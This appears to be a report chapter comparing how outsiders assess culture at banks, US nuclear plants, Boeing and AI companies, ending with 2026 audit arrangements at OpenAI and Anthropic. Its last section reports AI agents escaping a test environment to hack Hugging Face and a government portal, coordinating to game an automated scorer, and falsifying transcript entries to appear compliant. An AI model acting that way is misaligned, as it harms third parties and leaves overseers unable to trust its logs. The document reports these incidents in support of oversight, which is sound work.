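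Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo tried the test on bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and reported in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019) that the reminder did not significantly increase dishonesty. Culture may differ between countries and banks, or the original result may partly reflect chance in a small sample. Many banks had refused to take part in the later study, and Cohn and his colleagues replied that those that agreed might be more honest than the rest. A supervisor cannot judge one bank from a single experiment at another. Similarly, findings about AI companies as a group would not establish what any one company is like.

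### Behaving well for the inspector

The ratings that Guiso and his colleagues used did not go to a regulator who could penalise the company. When employees know a supervisor will read a survey, they may give answers that protect their employer, and managers may hint at which answers to give. Staff may also exaggerate problems to get rid of a manager they dislike. Anonymity protects individuals but does not remove either motive.

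Directors may also behave differently when supervisors observe their board meetings. DNB quotes Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, as saying that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". Some of Conley and colleagues' interviewees agreed that directors could not keep up an act for long. But another chief executive had asked his colleagues, "Guys, what is happening here", because they were behaving so strangely. His board settled its disagreements beforehand in case the supervisors mistook them for dysfunction, although DNB regards open disagreement as healthy. An adviser said that his clients postponed sensitive topics until the observers had gone.

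DNB replies that it does not draw major conclusions from one meeting and uses the observation mainly to confirm what other methods have already shown. This precaution is reasonable, but it works best when the methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. If directors coordinate their self-assessments, interviews and conduct at the meeting, all three sources may agree and be misleading. Old minutes and emails are a safer check. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* notes the introduction of an "unobtrusive" indicator of culture. Such indicators avoid the problem by using existing records instead of questionnaire answers.

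Supervisors may also examine the wrong level of a bank. Several bankers complained that DNB concentrated on the boardroom, and one called middle managers the most important agents of change. DNB sometimes examines lower levels too, but broader studies take more staff and time.

### Contesting a judgement, or naming a manager

A bank can dispute an official's calculation of its capital by redoing the sums, but it has no comparable way to dispute a finding that its directors defer too much to the chief executive. DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* says the central bank does not prescribe a single model for every institution. This gives banks freedom but leaves them without a rule they can show they have followed. One in-house lawyer told Conley and colleagues that officials who turned broad principles into their own rules escaped democratic control.

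Supervisors answer that judgement is unavoidable and that their internal challenge sessions limit personal bias. DNB says it looks for minimum requirements and for behaviour that is harmful anywhere, such as groupthink, and does not design an ideal culture. It tried a numerical measure in an early pilot but dropped it, and its staff now reject that approach because they think banks would start ticking boxes. The challenge sessions probably catch some errors, but the challengers also work for supervisors, so a bank that wanted an independent second opinion would have to find one itself.

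The UK instead made senior bankers individually accountable. Its Financial Conduct Authority dropped a planned review of culture across the banks at the end of 2015, and the Senior Managers Regime came into force in March 2016. Under this regime, each senior banker has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the statement covers, regulators can penalise that banker for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia introduced similar rules for its largest banks in 2018.

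These rules let regulators treat part of the question about culture as a question about one person's conduct. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 because he had tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. They had to establish what he did and whether he had acted with due care, both of which he could have contested, but they did not have to decide whether Barclays had a culture of fear. However, such cases usually come after the misconduct, and managers may spend their time collecting documents to prove that they took reasonable steps.

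Supervisors disagree about how far to go. Starling Insights, a company that sells tools for assessing culture, collected officials' views in *Supervisors on Supervision*. In it, David Rule of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority said, "If we had a common evidentiary basis, life would be easier." Starling Insights also quotes DNB's Steven Maijoor, who is wary of concentrating too much on culture. He pointed out that employees may be less willing to speak up when a chief executive is also the dominant shareholder. Outsiders can often find out who controls a company, so they can get some indication of how freely its employees speak without having to ask them.

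### What the public sees

DNB keeps its reports on individual institutions confidential and removes names from every example it publishes. According to its handbook, trust between supervisors and the financial sector depends on this confidentiality, since people would say less if their words might become public. DNB's management also refused to let Conley and colleagues quote its staff, although it had cooperated with the interviews.

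Bank supervisors have a further reason for secrecy, because a published red rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. AI companies do not face that danger, so a regulator who examined their culture would have a weaker case for keeping the results secret, though the worry about candour would remain. APRA did publish a harsh report on a named bank, but that came after years of scandal, when the bank had little reputation left to protect and good reason to cooperate.

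In *De Nederlandsche Bank*, the UK's Financial Reporting Council says that the public must be convinced that changes have reached the core of financial institutions. DNB's anonymous summaries cannot convince anyone that a particular bank has changed. The supervisors may have learned a great deal from the bank's directors and staff, but its customers have to trust that DNB judged the bank correctly and insisted on the right changes. A legislature could reduce the need for this trust by asking a public audit office to read a sample of the files in confidence and report whether the evidence supported the findings and whether the banks did what the supervisors required.

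## Nuclear plants and Boeing: culture assessments compared with performance and records

Bank supervisors who judge a bank's culture to be poor have few independent figures to test that judgement against. American nuclear plants allow a better test because dozens of them do similar work under one regulator and record their unplanned shutdowns, human errors and lost output every year. Researchers could therefore check whether plants where staff describe a poor safety culture also perform worse. At the aircraft maker Boeing, an expert panel compared the company's safety manuals with what employees said about their work and found that the two often differed.

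### From a damaged reactor to a policy statement

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that corrosion had badly damaged the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns on nuclear safety, lists Davis-Besse among the plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them.

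The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, had already told their owners in 1996 that staff must feel free to raise concerns. After Davis-Besse, it considered whether to pay more attention to culture as a whole. In 2006 it revised its inspection programme to do so, according to its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. It then spent three years drafting a policy with plant owners, state regulators and others.

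The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result from a shared commitment to emphasise safety over competing goals. Like the IAEA's definition, it puts safety ahead of the schedule when the two conflict. The statement lists nine traits of a good culture, including leaders who show their commitment in their decisions, prompt correction of problems, freedom to raise concerns and a "questioning attitude", which the commission added to guard against complacency.

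But the NRC cannot enforce the standard, because a policy statement does not have the legal status of a rule. It tells companies what the agency expects of them and guides the agency's own staff. An inspector can cite a plant if a worker starts maintenance without the approved work order that the plant's procedures require. If everyone at the plant has stopped asking awkward questions, she cannot cite it for lacking a questioning attitude and has to wait until the habit leads someone to break a rule.

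Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocked the commission for announcing "how swell it would be" if plant owners had good safety cultures without requiring them to. The commission answered that it could still write a rule later, but thought a policy statement was a more effective way to engage the industry. The NRC also sensibly limits itself to monitoring how organisations perform, which "may serve as an indicator" of cultural problems. It "will not monitor or trend values", and it did not design the nine traits for use in inspections.

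### How inspectors infer culture from findings

NRC inspectors approach culture through the causes of particular lapses. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, describe the procedure under the rules of 2011:

1. An inspector documents a finding, for example that a maintenance worker had no approved work order.
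2. If she thinks the lapse reflects a wider weakness, such as poor control of work, she can tag the finding with the cause that contributed most. The tags belong to three "cross-cutting areas": human performance, finding and fixing problems, and a work environment in which people feel able to raise concerns.
3. NRC staff review the tags in the middle and at the end of each assessment cycle. In the first two areas, four findings with the same tag within 12 months count as a theme.
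4. If the staff also doubt that the plant is doing enough about the theme, they declare a "substantive cross-cutting issue".

Each tag refers to a documented event, so the plant can dispute both the event and the explanation, and another inspector can read the file. Tagging still involves judgement, since an inspector who already thinks a plant is sloppy may blame every lapse on sloppiness. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* says the NRC introduced its present oversight process in 2000 because critics found the previous one inconsistent and "overly subjective".

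The method also seems weakest where staff are afraid. No plant had a substantive issue in the third area, raising concerns, at the end of 2010 or 2011. This is weak evidence that workers felt free to speak, because a worker who keeps quiet doesn't leave an event for an inspector to document. The NRC can learn a little more from allegations, the concerns that workers or members of the public report to it directly. A sudden rise in allegations may mean that staff have lost confidence in the plant's own channels.

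Inspectors also do not rely entirely on a plant's own records. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that the NRC typically stations two resident inspectors at each plant. An NRC employee told her, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

How much inspectors find depends partly on how much they inspect, and the NRC has just reduced its inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says the agency voted on 25 March to adopt a leaner programme, which together with related changes cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC cites 25 years of improving performance. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC dropped five of the resident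 inspectors' procedures, which had turned up few problems, and moved their most important parts into others. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that new guidance, which took effect on 18 May, makes clear that not every performance deficiency will become an inspection finding.

These changes may be reasonable for reactors that run well, but they make it harder to judge a plant's safety culture from inspection findings. Suppose inspectors used to find five lapses in work control at a plant each year. If findings fell in proportion to inspection hours, they would now find about three, which is below the 2011 threshold for a theme, even though nobody at the plant had changed how they worked. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the commission, told Nilsen of a greater danger, saying that Japan had relied before the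 Fukushima meltdown on "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems.

### What a staff survey predicted

Morrow and Barnes of the NRC wrote the 2014 study with Koves of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. In the summer of 2010, INPO sent its survey to about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 of the responses were usable. These came from 63 sites, or 97% of the plants in the country. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The 60 statements that the researchers kept covered, for example, whether nuclear safety took priority over production, whether managers rewarded people for reporting problems, and whether employees were afraid to admit a mistake to their supervisor.

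Morrow and colleagues averaged the survey answers at each plant and compared them with 11 measures of performance from the year of the survey and the year after. A correlation of 0 means the two measures are unrelated, and −1 would mean that a higher survey score always went with proportionately fewer problems.

| Performance measure | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
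|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations to the NRC | Not significant | −0.36 |
| All findings with a cross-cutting tag | −0.39 | Not significant |
| Tagged findings on human performance | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Tagged findings on finding and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | Not significant | −0.26 |
| Extra NRC oversight because of poor performance | Not significant | −0.30 |
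| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | Not significant |
| Output lost to unplanned events | Not significant | −0.31 |
| Accidents that injured staff | Not significant | Not significant |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant, all in the expected direction. If the survey were unrelated to performance, about one would be significant by chance. So the survey measured something real about the plants, which is fair evidence that outsiders can learn about culture by asking staff.

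However, the survey accounted for only about 14% of the differences between plants in unplanned shutdowns in 2010, a figure found by squaring the correlation. If both measures followed a bell curve, a plant in the better half on the survey would have roughly a 62% chance of being in the better half on shutdowns, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A regulator could use the survey to decide which plant to visit first, but not to clear or condemn one. Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established a score that separates healthy cultures from unhealthy ones.

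The survey score was not significantly related in either year to the rate of accidents that injured staff, which companies often use as their main measure of safety. A plant can apparently prevent falls and burns well without being especially careful with its reactor.

The statements about personal responsibility are the most relevant to companies that ask for trust because their staff care. One was about whether employees saw it as their responsibility to raise concerns about nuclear safety. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and plants' scores were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Nearly everyone agreed, whether their plant performed well or badly, so the answers were about as informative as a company's public statement of concern. Answers about whether colleagues questioned things and reported problems promptly were much more useful. Plants that scored higher on these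 tended to have fewer allegations in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. AI companies should therefore survey staff mainly about what happens around them, and only briefly about how much they care.

Some of the agreement is between two judgements about culture. If an inspector tags a finding as poor decision-making and staff at the same plant complain of it too, that suggests both have noticed the same thing. This supports the inspectors' method, but it does not show that the plant is more dangerous. Shutdowns, impurities and lost output are better tests because they depend less on anyone's opinion of the culture.

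Even those measures cannot show that a good culture causes good performance. Staff answered the survey between mid-June and mid-August, when much of the 2010 record already existed. People whose reactor had shut down three times that spring may have rated the culture lower because of the shutdowns. An ageing plant short of money could also have frequent breakdowns and resentful staff without either causing the other.

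The results for 2011 avoid the first problem, since a survey cannot reflect events that have not happened yet. But a plant that ran badly in 2010 will often run badly in 2011 too, and the researchers did not adjust the later figures for earlier performance. They recommended repeating the survey over several years to see whether changes in culture come before changes in performance.

The study also provides little evidence about catastrophes. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that the researchers had to use smaller, more frequent events instead. The same habits plausibly lead to both, and investigators have blamed poor safety culture after several disasters, but a correlation with shutdowns does not prove that these habits also lead to catastrophes.

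### Boeing employees who certify for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the checks on new airliners. Congress has allowed some delegation since the 1920s, and a 2005 rule let the FAA authorise whole companies to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing received its first authorisations in 2009, and its certification unit has more than 1,000 people.

When Boeing designs a new part, its engineers prepare evidence that the part meets the safety rules. A member of the certification unit, who is also a Boeing employee, reviews the evidence or watches the test, then decides on the FAA's behalf whether the part complies. In that role, the employee is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. FAA officials oversee the unit. This gives the FAA access to expertise that would be expensive to duplicate, but Boeing pays the person whose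 decision may delay its aircraft. The NRC's resident inspectors also work on a company's premises every day, but the government pays them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress ordered an expert review of companies that hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The panel, which included NASA specialists, published its report in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven staff surveys, some run by the company and some by its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with people ranging from production workers to a Boeing board member.

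The panel found that Boeing had made retaliation against its certifiers harder. In 2021 the company separated the management of the certifiers' unit from the design engineers, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for them to consult. But the company could still punish certifiers through their salaries and the rankings that decide whom it furloughs first. A certifying engineer's company supervisor also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Some members of the unit said that managers had begun to treat them differently, or had reassigned them without being asked to.

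FAA employees described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached agreements that overruled the FAA's oversight team without consulting the team. An outsider who trusted a certificate because the FAA backed it would not have known this.

### What the manuals said and what staff said

Boeing also had a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for spotting hazards, assessing them and checking that precautions work. The FAA had accepted the system for the commercial aircraft business in 2020, and the panel agreed that the procedures matched the FAA's framework and the international one. The panel then asked employees about the procedures.

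| What Boeing had on paper | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| A safety management system that followed the official frameworks | Many employees did not know its purpose or procedures |
| "Speak Up", a confidential reporting channel that the company preferred staff to use | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
| A new reporting structure for certifying engineers | Some had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
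| A dashboard of safety indicators | Few employees, and not all managers, knew what the different measures were for |
| Counts of employees who had completed safety training | No measure of whether they had learned anything |

Some of the confusion came from the system's documents, which kept changing. When Boeing revised the main manual, its only explanation of the changes was "Major Rewrite". The panel thought Boeing had focused on satisfying regulators' requirements when writing the documents, which is close to what Michael Power warned about in his criticism of auditing.

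The panel also observed a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else at Boeing over safety culture. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, however, reports that managers almost always rate the culture higher than their workforce does, and that organisations differ mainly in the size of the gap. The panel did not measure the gap at Boeing, so readers cannot tell whether it was unusually large.

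The FAA panel's findings on fear have a similar weakness. The panel wrote that "some employees" hesitated to report concerns because the manager who set their pay might also investigate the report, but it did not publish how many interviewees said so. Ten frightened people out of 250 would call for a different response than 150 would. The panel acknowledged that it relied mainly on qualitative methods and urged Boeing to have outside professionals assess its culture regularly.

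Boeing arranged the logistics for the interviews, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them first. That probably made employees more guarded, so the criticisms they voiced anyway deserve some extra weight. The panel also asked Boeing for figures showing whether its efforts to protect the certifiers had worked. Boeing could easily have provided them if it had been monitoring its reforms, but it provided none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively checking.

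Some of the panel's most telling evidence was already public. In a 2023 document for shareholders, Boeing's chairman said that safety "remains paramount". The same document gave the formula for executives' 2022 annual bonuses, in which product safety made up about 4% of the award. Bonus formulas do not capture everything that executives stand to lose from a crash. Since 2020, for example, the board had been able to take back pay from those whose negligence compromised safety. Still, anyone could compare the chairman's statement with the formula without interviewing employees.

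In August 2023 Boeing also changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The 2020 law had required the FAA to mandate a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority. The panel noted the change but doubted that a regulator could easily enforce such a phrase, and it is hard to see what an inspector would check.

### What has changed at Boeing

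The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, and the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, cut that to 90 days, according to a statement for an April 2024 hearing from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell said that interference with the certifiers was still occurring. In September the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including nine addressed at least partly to the FAA itself, and said it was tracking the completion of each one (FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024)).

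As at Commonwealth Bank, completing the tasks does not prove that Boeing's culture has changed. Someone still has to ask its staff whether they now believe that Speak Up is anonymous.

The 2020 law also required the FAA to make safety management systems (SMS) compulsory for manufacturers. A Senate Commerce Committee statement called for "a real SMS with teeth". Making the systems compulsory lets the FAA enforce them. But Boeing already had a system that the FAA had accepted, so only requiring one would not have revealed what the panel learned from employees.

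### Checking documents against the people who use them

An NRC finding records something that happened at a plant, whereas most of the Boeing documents that proved unreliable described what was supposed to happen, such as how staff should report a concern or who should supervise an engineer. The Boeing case is therefore strong evidence against treating a manual, policy or organisation chart as proof of what happens in practice, but weaker evidence against relying on logs of tests, incidents and decisions. Frontier safety frameworks, like manuals and policies, mostly describe what is supposed to happen.

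Logs can also be misleading. Boeing's employees took most of their concerns to their managers, and the panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved them systematically. Even an accurate count of the reports in Speak Up, Boeing's reporting system, would therefore have given a regulator a poor idea of how many concerns there were.

These cases weaken the claim that formal controls give outsiders evidence. A control is evidence only if the people who work under it confirm that it operates as described, so someone has to be able to talk to them. Some of these checks would take little time. At Boeing, an inspector could have asked ten certifying engineers who their supervisor was and compared their answers with the organization chart. At an AI company, an inspector could pick three recent launches and ask the people who ran the safety tests how long they had, whether anyone objected,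 and what happened next. If their answers differ from the approval forms, the inspector has found a problem without judging anyone's sincerity.

Staff accounts also need checking. The panel's evidence on supervisors is convincing because the engineers' accounts conflicted with a specific document on a simple point of fact. Its evidence on retaliation is harder to assess, partly because the panel had signed confidentiality agreements and could not publish Boeing's internal documents.

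### What AI companies lack

Nobody could repeat the nuclear study at AI companies today. Morrow and colleagues noted that repeating it in another industry would require comparable surveys and solid measures of performance. AI companies have no common staff survey. They also have no equivalent of the unplanned shutdown, an event that every company counts the same way and that happens often enough to compare. Laws in California and the EU require companies to report serious incidents, but those should be rare, and the EU's code calls for very little information about near misses.

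Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a study comparing them could easily miss a real relationship between culture and performance. A correlation must be about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard with eight companies, compared with about 0.25 with 63 nuclear plants. If culture and performance were related as strongly at AI companies as survey scores and shutdowns were at nuclear plants in 2010, a study of eight companies would detect the relationship only about one time in seven. Researchers could compare teams instead of companies, or repeat the survey every few months, but answers from the same company are not independent of each other, so this would help less than surveying more companies would.

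A long record would help, but AI companies change faster than power plants. The NRC has run its present oversight process since 2000, on reactors whose average age is about 42 years. An AI company surveyed in June may have reorganised its teams and replaced its models by the following summer, leaving the survey out of date.

The government stations inspectors at reactors but not at AI companies. A resident inspector could sit in on launch decisions, read test logs the day staff write them, and learn which colleagues people avoid contradicting. She could also start collecting data that is now missing, such as how often a company approves a launch with a required test unfinished, or how often an AI agent exceeds its permissions. Before comparing companies' counts, she would have to check how closely each company monitors its agents, because closer monitoring will record more violations.

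## Outside investigators and auditors inside AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done. By mid-November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outsiders work inside the company. These outsiders are somewhat like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but the companies choose them and largely decide what they may read.

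### How the break-in came to light

Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 13 July | The agents' activity builds up to an attack on Hugging Face, which peaks from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
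| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, publish a joint one of 91 pages |

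OpenAI made a public admission a day after it found the evidence. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI risked being exposed if it kept quiet. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of what it does when nobody else has noticed a problem.

In a less flattering case, OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The site was a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until weeks after it learned of the access. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the delay, such as working out what the agents had touched. A dated record of who at OpenAI knew, and who decided when to tell the government, would show whether it did.

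OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack was fairly candid about the company's failures, conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails OpenAI uses for customers would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had a working control but had not applied it to these internal tests. An auditor who examined only the company's products could have reported no problems in June.

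### What METR and Redwood were given to read

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The main evidence OpenAI gave them was a copy of an unsanctioned message board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

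The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Their written reasoning suggests that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. They already had a way to produce the right answers. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check that they had obtained the answers honestly, so they worked hard to make the transcripts look right. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

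In about 7% of the transcripts, agents complied only on paper, by deliberately falsifying entries. A log is therefore good evidence of what an AI agent did only if the agent cannot write to it. The falsifications that investigators found were small and easy to spot. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had secretly done anything more ambitious, but could not rule it out.

The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. An auditor would not normally use a client's own software to summarise the evidence, though nothing suggests that the model shielded OpenAI.

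OpenAI had planned for only one two-day visit, but the extra visits mattered. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, though the agreement does not seem to have required it to.

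### What they could not establish

The agreement covered seven questions, six of them about the models, their instructions and what the agents did and thought. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or its plans for putting things right. Wijk and colleagues neither saw OpenAI's report before it came out nor checked its claims.

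They could therefore explain the agents' motives much better than the company's. They had the private reasoning of more than a thousand agents but interviewed only nine researchers in any depth, mainly about the agents and the data. Several researchers told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An investigator interested in safety culture would have asked when those researchers first noticed this, whom they told, and why the July tests went ahead with reduced safeguards. Their answers would have shown more about how OpenAI treats warnings than the agents' transcripts could.

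METR had itself argued in July for a wider inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, which is a reasonable defence of what happened in August.

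OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in the private version, and OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public one. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

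A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and a law requiring companies to grant it after serious incidents. The comparison is useful because an airline cannot decide what crash investigators may ask.

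### What each kind of access can verify

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that danger can also come from how a company handles a model, for instance if its monitors miss some uses or it responds badly to worrying behaviour. Testers who have access only to the model cannot check how the company handles it, including whether anyone reads the alerts.

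One alternative is a compliance review, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company has followed its published safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed this in May 2025 in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a reviewer could have asked for the internal records that the Midas Project had no power to demand. But a company with a weak framework can pass easily, as it can under SB 53.

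*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes broader audits. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit. Without them, a company could use the word "audit" for both a week of guided interviews and a year of unrestricted access. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

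Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a longer period. Dario Amodei proposed them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised them for OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

| Form of access | What it can establish | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a finished model | What the model does under the tester's conditions | Risks during training and internal use |
| Incident investigation | What happened, within the agreed questions | Similar incidents that nobody has noticed |
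| Compliance review | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework is any good |
| Audit at a low level of assurance | Whether certain claims match the records supplied | Records that the company did not supply |
| Embedded evaluation | How controls work from day to day | Anything outside the permitted systems and contacts |

These forms also complement each other. For example, an embedded evaluator might notice that staff usually complete a required test after launch instead of before, and a compliance reviewer could then count how often that happened.

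### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

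Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

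OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside AI models. Their terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
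| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Redaction of confidential material; extra conditions on what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour | Redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

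Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo people will work within OpenAI for four months, and that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors will be able to compare management's account with an outsider's, a kind of report that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 did not have.

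METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself calls the scope less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine also objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual assessors and choose which staff they meet. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms mostly support these objections.

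OpenAI has also fallen short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but concluded that the terms did not amount to employee-level access. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". That may happen, and Transluce expects broader access early in 2027. Still, Altman's promise resembles the 2023 compute pledge, because people gave OpenAI credit in September for access it had not yet granted. This time outsiders learned of the gap in two months, because the evaluators had the right to publish their terms.

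### The White House accord and the state bills

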